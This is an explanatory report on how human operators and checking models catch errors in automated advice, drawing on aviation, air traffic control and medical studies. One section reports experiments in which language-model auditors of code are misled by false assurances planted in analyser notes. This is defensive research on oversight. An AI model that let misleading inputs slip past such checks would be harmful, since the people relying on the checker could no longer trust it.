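With a critiquing system, the operator solves the problem first and the software comments only if it finds a fault, so the operator searches the evidence before the software's answer can narrow the search. A critiquing system can also be useful when its knowledge is incomplete. To recommend the best airport, a system has to weigh everything that matters to the decision, but a critiquing system that knows only runway lengths can still object to an airport whose runway is too short.

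In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic for blood banks. AIDA was an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' knowledge. Before a transfusion, medical technologists have to identify the patient's antibodies, because these can attack some donors' red cells. They test the patient's blood against cells of known types and rule out antibodies one by one. In doing so, they can make mistakes that software can recognise, such as ruling out an antibody that the results still allow.

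One group of technologists solved the cases with AIDA's critiques, and a control group solved them without decision support. The group with critiques had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four test cases (*p* < 0.000005), though the *p*-value does not measure how many errors the critiques prevented. The result shows that critiques can catch people's errors. It does not show whether critiquing is better than recommending, because the control group received no recommendations. The argument for critiquing as a way to catch the system's own errors is less direct, because it rests on the operator having an independent answer to compare with the system's output.

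A system that critiques the operator's plan saves little work, because the operator must first produce a plan, which was the hard part for the sketchers who needed six attempts. The operator also has to enter the plan in a form the software can read, and a controller with two converging aircraft may not have time to do that.

Changing the system's role does not correct errors in its knowledge either. A critic with the same rules as the flight-planning testbed would have warned against the better western route in Case 3 because of the turbulence, but not against the eastern one. A pilot who followed that warning would have made the same mistake as the pilots who followed the system's suggestion. If the critic lacks relevant information, it gives no warning, and an operator may take this as approval.

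Unjustified objections are also a problem, especially for skilled operators. Suppose 950 of an operator's 1,000 plans are sound, and a critic objects to 60% of the faulty plans and 4% of the sound ones. It raises 30 justified objections and 38 unjustified ones. If a better operator makes 990 sound plans out of 1,000, the same critic raises six justified objections and about 40 unjustified ones. That operator will soon learn to dismiss the critic's objections, so a critic probably has to be much more selective for experts than for trainees.

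### Supporting each step

Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots follow the situation but leaves the conclusion to them. They divided 32 pilots equally among four versions of the diversion aid. The simplest was a table of airport data that pilots opened only in an emergency. The second also recommended up to three airports. The continuous version made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow and red, both in normal flight and in an emergency. The last version combined the two approaches, marking possible problems in normal flight and recommending airports in an emergency. The advice came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from a learned model.

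The Hanover scenario tested pilots for over-reliance. Choosing Hanover without considering the other flights diverted there from Hamburg counted as over-reliance.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations made the error more likely than data alone did (*p* = 0.02). The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least as large as six against four, in the same direction, about 30% of the time, and one at least as large as six against three about 16% of the time.

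Only two pilots in the recommendation group avoided Hanover. Both had thought of the traffic, and both were among the three in that group who set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

Continuous support misled pilots in a different way, by making minor problems look serious. Several alternatives, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Pilots with the plain table either dismissed the wet runways or did not mention them. Many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they knew the braking conditions were acceptable. A system's hints can therefore influence a decision even when it recommends nothing.

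Continuous support did not slow pilots down, although the researchers had expected it to. After an engine failure, pilots with the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner on average than those with data alone. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Pilots who had followed the hints often had Casablanca in mind already, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, whereas pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it from the beginning.

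This advantage depends on preparing for the right problem. Handling the engine failure took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved and the pilots' knowledge of the nearby airports went out of date. When Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

Zhang and colleagues also describe medical systems that help with a step in diagnosis without giving a diagnosis. One tool, by Lindvall and colleagues, leads a pathologist through the regions of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, but does not show how the model classified them. Its designers set it to suggest regions very readily, so that a pathologist who finds no tumour in them can be fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear. The tool still depends on the model not missing a region, because the pathologist has little reason to search elsewhere.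 A proposed redesign of a sepsis tool would suggest laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty about a patient.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but adds a step that makes the operator think before accepting it. Zhang and colleagues list three forms: showing the recommendation only after the user has made an initial decision, delaying the recommendation, and making the user wait before moving on to the next task. In the best-known test of the idea with AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduce over-reliance. Unsurprisingly, users liked them less, since the steps are meant to interrupt people who would rather get on with the task.

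Some of Zhang's pilots proposed the same thing without prompting, comparing it to cockpit practice. When a captain announces a preferred airport, the first officer finds it hard to disagree. One captain therefore tries to let the other pilot speak first, to get two independent opinions. Crews already accept the burden of forming an opinion first when the adviser is human, so professionals may tolerate cognitive forcing better than its ratings suggest.

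A more serious drawback is that the operator works without help when help might be most useful. Continuous support is meant to avoid this by assisting the operator's own reasoning. Working unaided can also delay the decision. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots with no AI help took well over a minute longer to decide, which gives a rough idea of the possible delay. Requiring the operator to answer first is easier to justify for a scan that can wait than for two aircraft on converging tracks.

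Deciding before seeing the advice can also make operators cling to their own answer. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and requiring operators to decide first raises the share of its errors they catch from 40% to 60%. That prevents ten wrong decisions. If it also makes them reject one more percentage point of the right advice, it adds nine or ten wrong decisions, which cancels nearly all the gain. A trial of cognitive forcing that reports only over-reliance can therefore make a step with little or no net benefit look effective.

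Wrong advice can still mislead people who answer before seeing it. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, everyone answered first, yet some still switched to a wrong answer. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much answering first helped.

### A second model as checker

If operators lack the time or inclination to check, a developer can give the job to a second AI model. Like the operator, that model receives another system's output and has to judge whether it is correct. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how well language models judge such output when they look for security flaws in code.

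Each model read a piece of code together with notes from an analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true and others were deliberately false. The false notes claimed either that the code contained a safety check that was missing (a false assurance) or that it lacked a check that was there (a false alarm). The models could detect either kind by reading the code. The study covered 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies, but did not include any of the leading American models.

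False assurances misled the models much more easily than false alarms did. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. On code that was already fixed, false alarms raised the share it judged correctly from 67% to 79%, because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. Seven models that the researchers had not used before showed the same imbalance on average. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model.

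The DeepSeek model disputed 28% of the false assurances during ordinary audits, compared with 80% of the false alarms. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It was therefore able to find the false assurances, and missed most of them in ordinary audits mainly because it didn't check them. An assurance, unlike an alarm, gives a model nothing specific to search for and suggests that no more checking is needed. Operators' omission errors can arise in a similar way.

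Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims that still needed checking raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but by only seven or eight points on new code, which was not statistically significant. A separate checking step worked better. The model first tested each claim against the code, and a list of the failed claims was then supplied for a fresh audit. In a preplanned test on new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. An Alibaba model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

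Liu and Gao also tried a version of cognitive forcing on the DeepSeek model, which had to audit the code before it saw the notes. This made true notes slightly more useful, with a gain of five percentage points, but did little against false assurances. These exploratory tests covered only one model, so they do not establish how deciding first affects people. Whether the same pattern holds for operators is worth testing, since forming an opinion first may help them use good advice but not lead them to check a reassuring claim.

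A checking model can also reject too much correct advice. In the separate checking step, the DeepSeek model rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, though only 2% of its true assurances. The audits that followed were no less accurate with true notes, but the auditing model could still read the code directly. An operator who sees only the checker's verdict would have no comparable safeguard. A diversion aid would be safer if it displayed the original warning beside the checker's objection instead of deleting the warning.

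The benefit also depends on the checker having different information or different weaknesses from the system it checks. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and a second model catches 60% of them, leaving 20. If 25 of the errors occur because neither model has the relevant information, such as the traffic building up at Hanover, the second model catches only 60% of the other 25, or 15, and 35 remain. The operator is least likely to question these remaining errors because two systems agree. A checker that uses live traffic data would add more protection than a better model using the same airport table.

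## What should the interface show so that an error can be seen?

Errors are easier to catch when the display shortens the time each check takes. With the system that was wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who spent 30 seconds on each check needed more than ten hours to catch one error. If a better display cuts each check to three seconds, the operator needs just over an hour.

The effort of checking an AI's answer seems to affect whether people do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against the value of being right when they choose whether to do a task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, perhaps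 because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

The researchers tested this with 731 online participants, who had to find the way out of mazes with four possible exits each. A simulated AI recommended an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted a wrong exit |
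|---|---|
| Drew the AI's route on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a hard maze | Less often |
| Wrote the route as a list of turns | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a hard maze, in blue after it crossed a wall | Never, among 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Less often |

The drawn route helped on hard mazes because following a line is much easier than searching a large maze. The written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace each turn themselves.

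The blue line is less impressive than it looks, because those 15 people saw about 45 wrong recommendations between them and the true error rate could still be a few per cent. Software that can colour a route after it crosses a wall has also already detected the error, so it could have withheld the recommendation. Displays matter most for errors that software cannot detect by itself, such as a diversion to an airport that is about to fill up.

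### Explanations that an operator can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Much research has tried to make explanations faithful, meaning they accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider this less important for a single decision, because a model can reason exactly as described and still be wrong.

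Fok and Weld list results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, including spotting fake reviews, predicting reoffending and treating sepsis. In five of these, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and Fok and Weld judged that only these five had explanations that allowed verification. In three others, the combination also did better than either alone, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

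An explanation that does not let the operator verify the AI's answer can mislead in two ways. It may give a credible reason for a wrong answer. For example, a model may classify a film review as positive and highlight the opening praise, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The explanation may also lead the operator to reject a right answer by giving a bad reason for it.

A captain using the imaginary diversion aid can check the explanation "runway 2,400 metres, landing distance 1,900 metres", but not "runway length contributed 30% of the score", even if the second describes the software perfectly. The first explanation shows only that the aircraft can stop on the runway, not that the airport is the best choice.

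### Raw data, inputs and assumptions

The simplest way to support checking is to show the raw data beside the advice, but the data also have to be arranged so that comparing the two takes little effort. The students in Skitka's first experiment had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The best display may depend on whether the operator has to notice a failure or diagnose it. Burns (2000) compared displays for detecting sensor failures in a power plant. Operators noticed failures fastest with a display that did little to combine related readings, but they diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the display that combined readings most. A designer may therefore need to show individual readings as well as how they fit together.

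Operators cannot tell from raw data that the system ignored a factor. The flight-planning computer in Layton's experiment treated the weather forecast as certain, and the diversion aid in Zhang's experiment did not account for traffic at Hanover. A short note beside the recommendation, such as "forecast treated as exact" or "traffic not considered", would have given pilots a specific reason to doubt it, though neither experiment tested such a note.

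The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) recommends letting users see which factors a tool considered and how it weighted them. A user who sees that the tool based a suggested route only on weather and arrival time, for example, can reject the route after hearing that a runway at the destination has closed.

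One proposal for avoiding clutter is to hide the list of factors the system leaves out until the user asks for it. But operators have little reason to open the list unless they already doubt the advice, and commission errors, in which an operator follows wrong advice, often happen because the operator doesn't doubt it. It is probably better to always show the one or two most dangerous omissions beside the recommendation and put the rest on a second screen.

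### Confidence

A confidence figure can direct the operator's checks to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. This works best if the figures are calibrated, as in this example:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **870** | **130** |

An operator who has time to check only 100 recommendations can check the group with 60% confidence, which contains 40 errors. A random 100 would contain 13 on average. But this leaves 90 errors unchecked, 30 of them among the recommendations with 95% confidence.

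If the system made the same recommendations but stated confidences of 99%, 95% and 90%, these would be too high by 4, 15 and 30 percentage points. The calibration error would be about 10 points, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group. The operator could still see which group is riskiest, but would expect 10 errors in it instead of 40 and might decide not to check.

Confidence figures can be well calibrated and still not help operators find errors. If the system stated 87% confidence for every recommendation, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 870 of the 1,000 are right, but operators could not use the figure to choose which ones to check.

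An overall reliability figure has the same limitation. Zingale and Woroch describe an experiment by Wiegmann (2002) in which participants used an aid without knowing that it was right 80% of the time. Some accepted about 95% of its advice. Others accepted about 82%, roughly matching its accuracy, and did worse. With two possible answers, accepting everything gives 80% accuracy, but rejecting a random fifth gives only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Knowing the average might have stopped people from rejecting advice at random, but it could not have shown them which advice was wrong.

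Information about particular conditions is more useful. In another experiment described by Zingale and Woroch, novices rerouted simulated flights with a tool that used two algorithms, one better for westbound traffic and the other for eastbound. A label on the screen showed which algorithm was running. Participants who had learned how the algorithms differed used the tool more effectively than the others, who did not know what the label meant.

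The interface can also show how accurate the system has been recently. One American tool for planning flight departures around storms uses a weather system that continuously scores the forecasts it made 30, 60 and 120 minutes earlier. Some air traffic managers display these scores to decide how far to trust the current forecast. The scores measure actual performance, unlike a model's estimate of its own confidence, but they may be out of date if the weather changes suddenly.

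Zingale and Woroch advise designers to provide a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable, citing studies in which imperfect aids still improved performance. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a warning of a possible collision may be worth giving at a much lower probability, and an instruction to shut down an engine would need to be far more than 70% reliable.

### Alternatives

An operator who sees only one recommendation may be able to tell that it would work, but not whether it is the best option. Fok and Weld illustrate this with the task of finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. Drawing the route to the recommended exit shows only that a person can reach it. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would let people check the recommendation, though they did not test this.

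Layton and colleagues' proposal to show pilots the best route in each direction follows the same logic. But in their third case, pilots would still have needed a reason to doubt the weather forecast.

The FAA handbook recommends showing one option when the tool is reliable and several when it is not. This follows the results of the experiments with novices, who did better with one recommendation from a reliable tool and with three from an unreliable one. The handbook also recommends showing fewer options when workload is high. The two recommendations conflict when a busy controller is using an unreliable tool, because the controller needs alternatives but has little time to compare them.

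Alternatives from the same system can also share a fault. If an aid has no traffic data, the three airports it recommends may all be filling up. Showing them side by side makes it easier to compare runway lengths and flight times, but does not reveal the missing information.

### Warnings that a case is outside the design domain

The interface should warn operators when a case is outside the operational design domain, even if it also shows a confidence figure. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied X-rays of the arm and hand using a model that had performed well on its original test images. The model was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. In one patient, it missed an abnormality with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

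An operator who used confidence to decide what to check would probably have skipped that patient. Software could produce a separate warning by checking, for example, whether the image came from an unfamiliar type of scanner, or whether an aircraft's reported position matches its position on radar.

The warning should also identify the problem. A radiographer who reads "unfamiliar scanner" can judge whether the difference matters, whereas "use with caution" could apply to every image. Zingale and Woroch recommend placing information about unfavourable conditions prominently on the main display. They also recommend conspicuous notices when a tool fails, because failures are rare and operators may keep relying on the tool without noticing.

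Some limits of the domain are hard to monitor, so the display should also show which conditions the software checks. Otherwise operators may assume that a case without a warning is inside the domain.

### Heatmaps

Many medical imaging systems explain their output with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Rainey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people judge X-rays. Their survey gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three examinations each from a set of 21. Participants first looked for an abnormality without help. They then saw the heatmap, and finally the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with its confidence.

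| Participants and AI diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis | Overall change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| All, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell as soon as they saw the heatmap and fell a little further after the diagnosis, which suggests that the heatmap did not expose the AI's errors. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%.

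A heatmap on an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence for a fracture, but not whether the bone is broken there. If the model has overlooked a fracture, the heatmap may draw attention to a healthy part of the image. Operators can easily spot an error from a heatmap only when it highlights something clearly irrelevant. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.

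The size of these effects is uncertain. Statistical tests found clear differences only when the AI was right and on examinations with an abnormality, so the drops in accuracy when the AI was wrong may be partly due to chance. Forty participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation, which may help explain why unaided accuracy was just 52%. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether a diagnosis works better with or without a heatmap.

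The AI's feedback raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 60.6%, even though the AI was right on only 57% of the examinations. A hospital could reasonably value that gain, but it would be wrong to rely on the heatmap to protect patients when the AI makes a mistake.

### Drawing the limits of the task on the screen

In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in the early 1990s, the designer works out the physical limits of the task and draws them on the screen, rather than explaining the model. The operator can then see whether a plan from a person or a machine stays within those limits.

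In air traffic control, a display called the solution space diagram shows which headings and speeds would keep an aircraft safely apart from others. Controllers normally have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Direction within the ring represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangular zone of headings and speeds that would eventually bring the two aircraft too close. If the software recommends a heading and speed inside a zone, the controller can see the problem without knowing how the software works.

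However, the diagram depends on accurate data. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied a case in which the radar shows an aircraft in the right place, but the no-go zone is based on a position broadcast by the aircraft that lags 7.5 nautical miles behind. The zone is then in the wrong place, and the diagram can show a safe gap where there is none.

An attentive controller can sometimes spot the fault, because each zone should point towards the aircraft that caused it. A 7.5-mile error, seen from the side, shifts that direction by about 21 degrees when the aircraft is 20 miles away, but by less than 9 degrees at 50 miles. The researchers did not expect anyone to notice the shift beyond 50 miles.

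Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, tested the diagram. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and the software carried it out if they did nothing. The advice was scripted, but participants believed it came from a computer. Half of them could also click on a zone to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone.

In complex traffic, participants with this help were significantly more likely to identify the faulty aircraft and explain what was wrong (*p* = 0.046). This is modest evidence, given the small groups and the number of comparisons. The help did not significantly increase how often participants rejected faulty advice, and both groups accepted a lot of it.

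The experiment's design was part of the reason. Participants could steer an aircraft themselves only after receiving advice about it, so many used the buttons mainly to gain control, and the "accept" button was more conveniently placed. Participants could therefore accept a recommendation and immediately replace it with their own plan.

The results also suggest that people need to learn to use such a display. The quickest way to check a recommendation was to click on the zones closest to it, but only three of the eight participants with the extra help discovered this. Two of those three rejected nearly all the faulty advice.

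Unlike explanations attached to advice, ecological displays remain useful when the system gives no advice. If the software fails to detect a conflict, there is no recommendation to explain, but the diagram can still show an aircraft heading into a no-go zone. A controller who opens the diagram can catch an omission error as well as a commission error. But a display that reveals many workable plans may lead operators to replace sound advice with their own ideas. Several participants in the Delft experiment did this, and some created new conflicts they then had to resolve.

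### Advice in the operator's own style

Air traffic controllers can often resolve a conflict in several safe ways, so they may reject good advice just because they would have done something else. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether controllers would accept advice more often if it matched their own style. Sixteen professional controllers received advice that they thought came from automation. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions, and half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

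Even so, the controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project. One possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same problem the same way. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 controllers and trainees the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one measure, such as which aircraft they turned, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

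A later experiment used machine learning and had less clear results. For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The advice followed either the individual controller's style, the group's typical style or a mathematical optimum. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, but in one of the Swedish scenarios they clearly preferred advice in their own or the group's style.

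The researchers also varied how much the display revealed about the advice. The simplest version showed only the recommended heading, the next added the solution space diagram, and the fullest also gave the reason in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. The extra information did not significantly increase acceptance overall, but controllers who preferred a different separation tended to change the advice more when they could see the system's target. Westin and colleagues point out that understanding a recommendation better may lead someone to disagree with it.

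None of these experiments measured whether controllers could detect errors. In the follow-up with 14 participants, Westin and colleagues told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so a rejection usually expressed a preference. A controller who accepts everything without looking has a perfect acceptance rate when all the advice is sound, but would let every error through if some of it were wrong.

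Personalised advice could make errors harder to notice. A model that learns from a controller's past decisions may also learn that controller's mistakes, so its wrong advice would look familiar to them. Matching the operator's style may still be worthwhile because it reduces unnecessary rejections, but a safety test would need to include wrong advice in that style.

### Clutter and alert fatigue

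Every addition to a display takes time to read. A panel that takes four seconds to read adds about 67 minutes over 1,000 recommendations. The panel is worth reading if it replaces a 30-second search, but not if it only repeats what the operator already knows. Operators will probably learn to ignore a panel that rarely affects their decisions, even when it contains a warning they need.

Too many alerts cause a similar problem, known as alert fatigue. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) write that frequent false alarms erode clinicians' trust and make them less responsive to alerts. Besides adjusting the alert threshold, they suggest giving alerts different levels of urgency and suppressing those that add nothing, for example while staff are already resuscitating the patient.

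Sending alerts to a different person can help too. With Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a rapid response nurse can review the model's output and call in others if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that this approach was associated with faster antibiotic treatment. The result does not separate the benefit of the nurse's review from that of the model, but a dedicated reviewer can spend time on a doubtful alert without interrupting everyone else.

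Designers of air traffic control systems have to balance the same concerns. The FAA's *Signal Design Handbook* (2025) gives guidance on creating and modifying controllers' alarms, alerts and warnings. Zingale and Woroch's 2019 handbook deals more directly with decision support, but they acknowledge that it rests on limited research. They drew on studies of automation in various fields, experiments with novices and interviews with six traffic specialists. Their recommendations are a sensible starting point for a prototype, which designers then need to test with experienced controllers under a realistic workload.

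Suppression can silence alerts that matter, as can the eight-hour mute tested on the sepsis model. For example, a patient being resuscitated for sepsis may also start bleeding. Designers can limit this risk by suppressing only alerts about the condition staff are already treating and keeping a small symbol on the screen while alerts are off.

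## How can operators correct an error in time, and what training helps?

An operator who has seen an error still has to correct it before it does harm. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, describe how to work out whether there is enough time. The available time window runs from the event that makes intervention necessary to the hazard. The time on procedure runs from the same event until the operator's action has removed the danger.

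The time on procedure has three parts. Detection is the time spent noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. Reaction is the time spent carrying out the action. Machine response is the time the equipment then needs, such as the seconds a car takes to brake. The operator succeeds only if the total fits within the time window.

### The time budget

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same altitude, with a combined speed of 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An aid should alert the controller when the aircraft are 30 miles apart, but it fails to do so. From that point, they will be within five miles of each other in 100 seconds unless someone changes their course, speed or altitude.

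| Step | Part of the budget | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the tracks are converging | Detection | 35 seconds |
| Establish that the aid has missed the conflict | Detection | 15 seconds |
| Choose a safe altitude for one aircraft | Detection | 10 seconds |
| Give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it | Reaction | 10 seconds |
| The aircraft descends 1,000 feet | Machine response | 40 seconds |
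| **Total** | | **110 seconds** |

The controller does everything right but acts ten seconds too late, so the aircraft are only 2.5 miles apart horizontally when they reach 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The instruction and descent take 50 seconds however quickly the controller thinks, which leaves 50 seconds of the 100-second window for noticing, understanding and deciding. A display that cut the time to notice from 35 seconds to 20 would bring the total down to 95 seconds, just inside the window.

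Even when an operator's average time fits inside the window, some attempts may finish too late, because the same person takes longer on some occasions than on others. Sherry and Bashatah propose measuring the share of late attempts, and treat less than 0.1% as acceptable. Suppose the controller's total time averages 90 seconds and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five seconds. About 2.3% of attempts would take longer than 100 seconds. To meet the proposed limit, the average would have to fall to about 84 seconds. Real response times can have a long tail of very slow cases, so even an 84-second average may be too slow.

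Aircraft certification rules assume much faster responses. Sherry and Bashatah cite US flight-test guidance that allows one second to detect an autopilot malfunction and three seconds to react. They trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, unlike pilots on routine flights. A total of four seconds may be reasonable when an aircraft suddenly rolls, but it's far too short when a recommendation is plausible but wrong, because the pilot feels no jolt and needs some thought to refute it.

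Sometimes no operator could correct an error in time. Sherry and Bashatah examined crashes of cars with automated features, including ten rear-end collisions with usable data. In three, the driver could have avoided the collision by braking harder. In the other seven, the driver would have had to brake harder than Sherry and Bashatah considered feasible. Better training would not have helped those seven drivers, who needed an earlier warning, a lower speed or automatic braking.

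### Ways to correct wrong advice

An operator can respond to a wrong recommendation in several ways, and each requires different knowledge. The imaginary diversion aid has recommended Hanover, which is filling up with other flights.

| Correction | What the captain does | What the captain needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Dismisses Hanover | Another airport in mind, or time to find one |
| Edit | Keeps Hanover but changes the route or arrival time | Confidence that the rest of the plan still holds |
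| Change the constraints and ask again | Excludes airports that are taking diverted flights | Knowledge of what the aid left out, and a setting for it |
| Fall back on a procedure | Goes to the alternate airport in the flight plan | A procedure that fits the situation |
| Take over by hand | Plans the diversion from charts and weather reports | Up-to-date knowledge of the flight, and practice |

Rejecting the aid's advice is the quickest correction, but it leaves the original problem unsolved. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space cabin while a conventional automated aid diagnosed faults. To repair a fault, a student had to send the right repair order and then control the affected part by hand for 60 seconds. After a wrong order, manual control continued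 until the student found the right one. A student who rejected the aid's diagnosis therefore had to choose among the other possible faults while keeping the oxygen in range.

Operators are therefore tempted to accept advice that looks doubtful. Several pilots in Layton's flight-planning experiment went back to the computer's poor suggestion because they had no third option. The airline pilots whom Zhang interviewed always keep a workable backup plan, so they lose much less by rejecting a recommendation.

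Editing suits errors that affect only one part of the output. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 11 of which concerned administrative work. In all 11, the AI drafted text such as a clinical note or a set of billing codes, and a person checked it and signed it off. Specialists in one study treated the AI's codes as a "rough draft" and could replace one wrong code without touching the others. In a flight plan, by contrast, changing the altitude also changes the fuel and the arrival time. Editing can also anchor people to the draft, so they correct its details but keep a bad overall plan.

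Operators can change the constraints and let the software replan, but they have to know which constraint is at fault. In Layton's experiment, the computer would have offered the better route only to pilots who thought to relax its limits on turbulence and precipitation. Operators also have to check the new answer, which takes more of the available time.

If time is short, the operator may need to act before finding out why the system was wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests that operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. The controller in the example could order a descent as soon as the tracks converge, after checking that the lower altitude is free, and investigate the aid's failure later. That cuts the total by 15 seconds, to 95. This works because the descent is safe whatever caused the failure. A doctor often has no such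 response, because the treatment for sepsis may not help a patient who is bleeding.

This approach doesn't work for failures that become dangerous within seconds, which Bainbridge says need an automatic response. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argues that they shouldn't build the process.

### Getting the correction back to the developers

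After one captain corrects a bad recommendation, the system can still give the same one to the next captain. To prevent this, the developers need to know what data the system had, what it recommended, which version was running, what the operator did instead and why, and how it turned out. With that record they can reproduce the error and determine whether it came from bad data, the model, the alert threshold or a case the system wasn't designed to handle. Until they have fixed it, they can warn other crews.

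Developers should not retrain a model on operators' rejections alone. The second operator in the opening example rejected 68 recommendations, but only 30 were wrong. Treating every rejection as a correction would train the model to count the other 38 as errors. The rejections also leave out the 20 wrong recommendations that this operator accepted. Someone has to compare a sample of both rejected and accepted recommendations with what happened afterwards.

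Operators also have to be willing to report problems. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) studied Turkish Airlines, where staff use AI tools for dispatch, crew rosters and maintenance. Using documents and interviews, the study found that the airline's "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes, encourages staff to report unexpected behaviour by the software. It did not track whether those reports led to changes in the software.

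### The out-of-the-loop problem

Taking over by hand is the last resort, and automation makes it harder. A person who has only been supervising a system loses track of the situation and may lose the skill to control it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's classic account of the problem covers industrial plants and aircraft with conventional automation.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the unusual cases. The operator then handles the hardest situations with the least practice. A skilled operator can change a plant's output smoothly in a few actions, but loses that fine timing without practice. Someone who has only supervised the automation for months may overshoot, correct too far the other way, and be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is poor.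 Because a takeover usually means that something is wrong, Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill and less other work than average.

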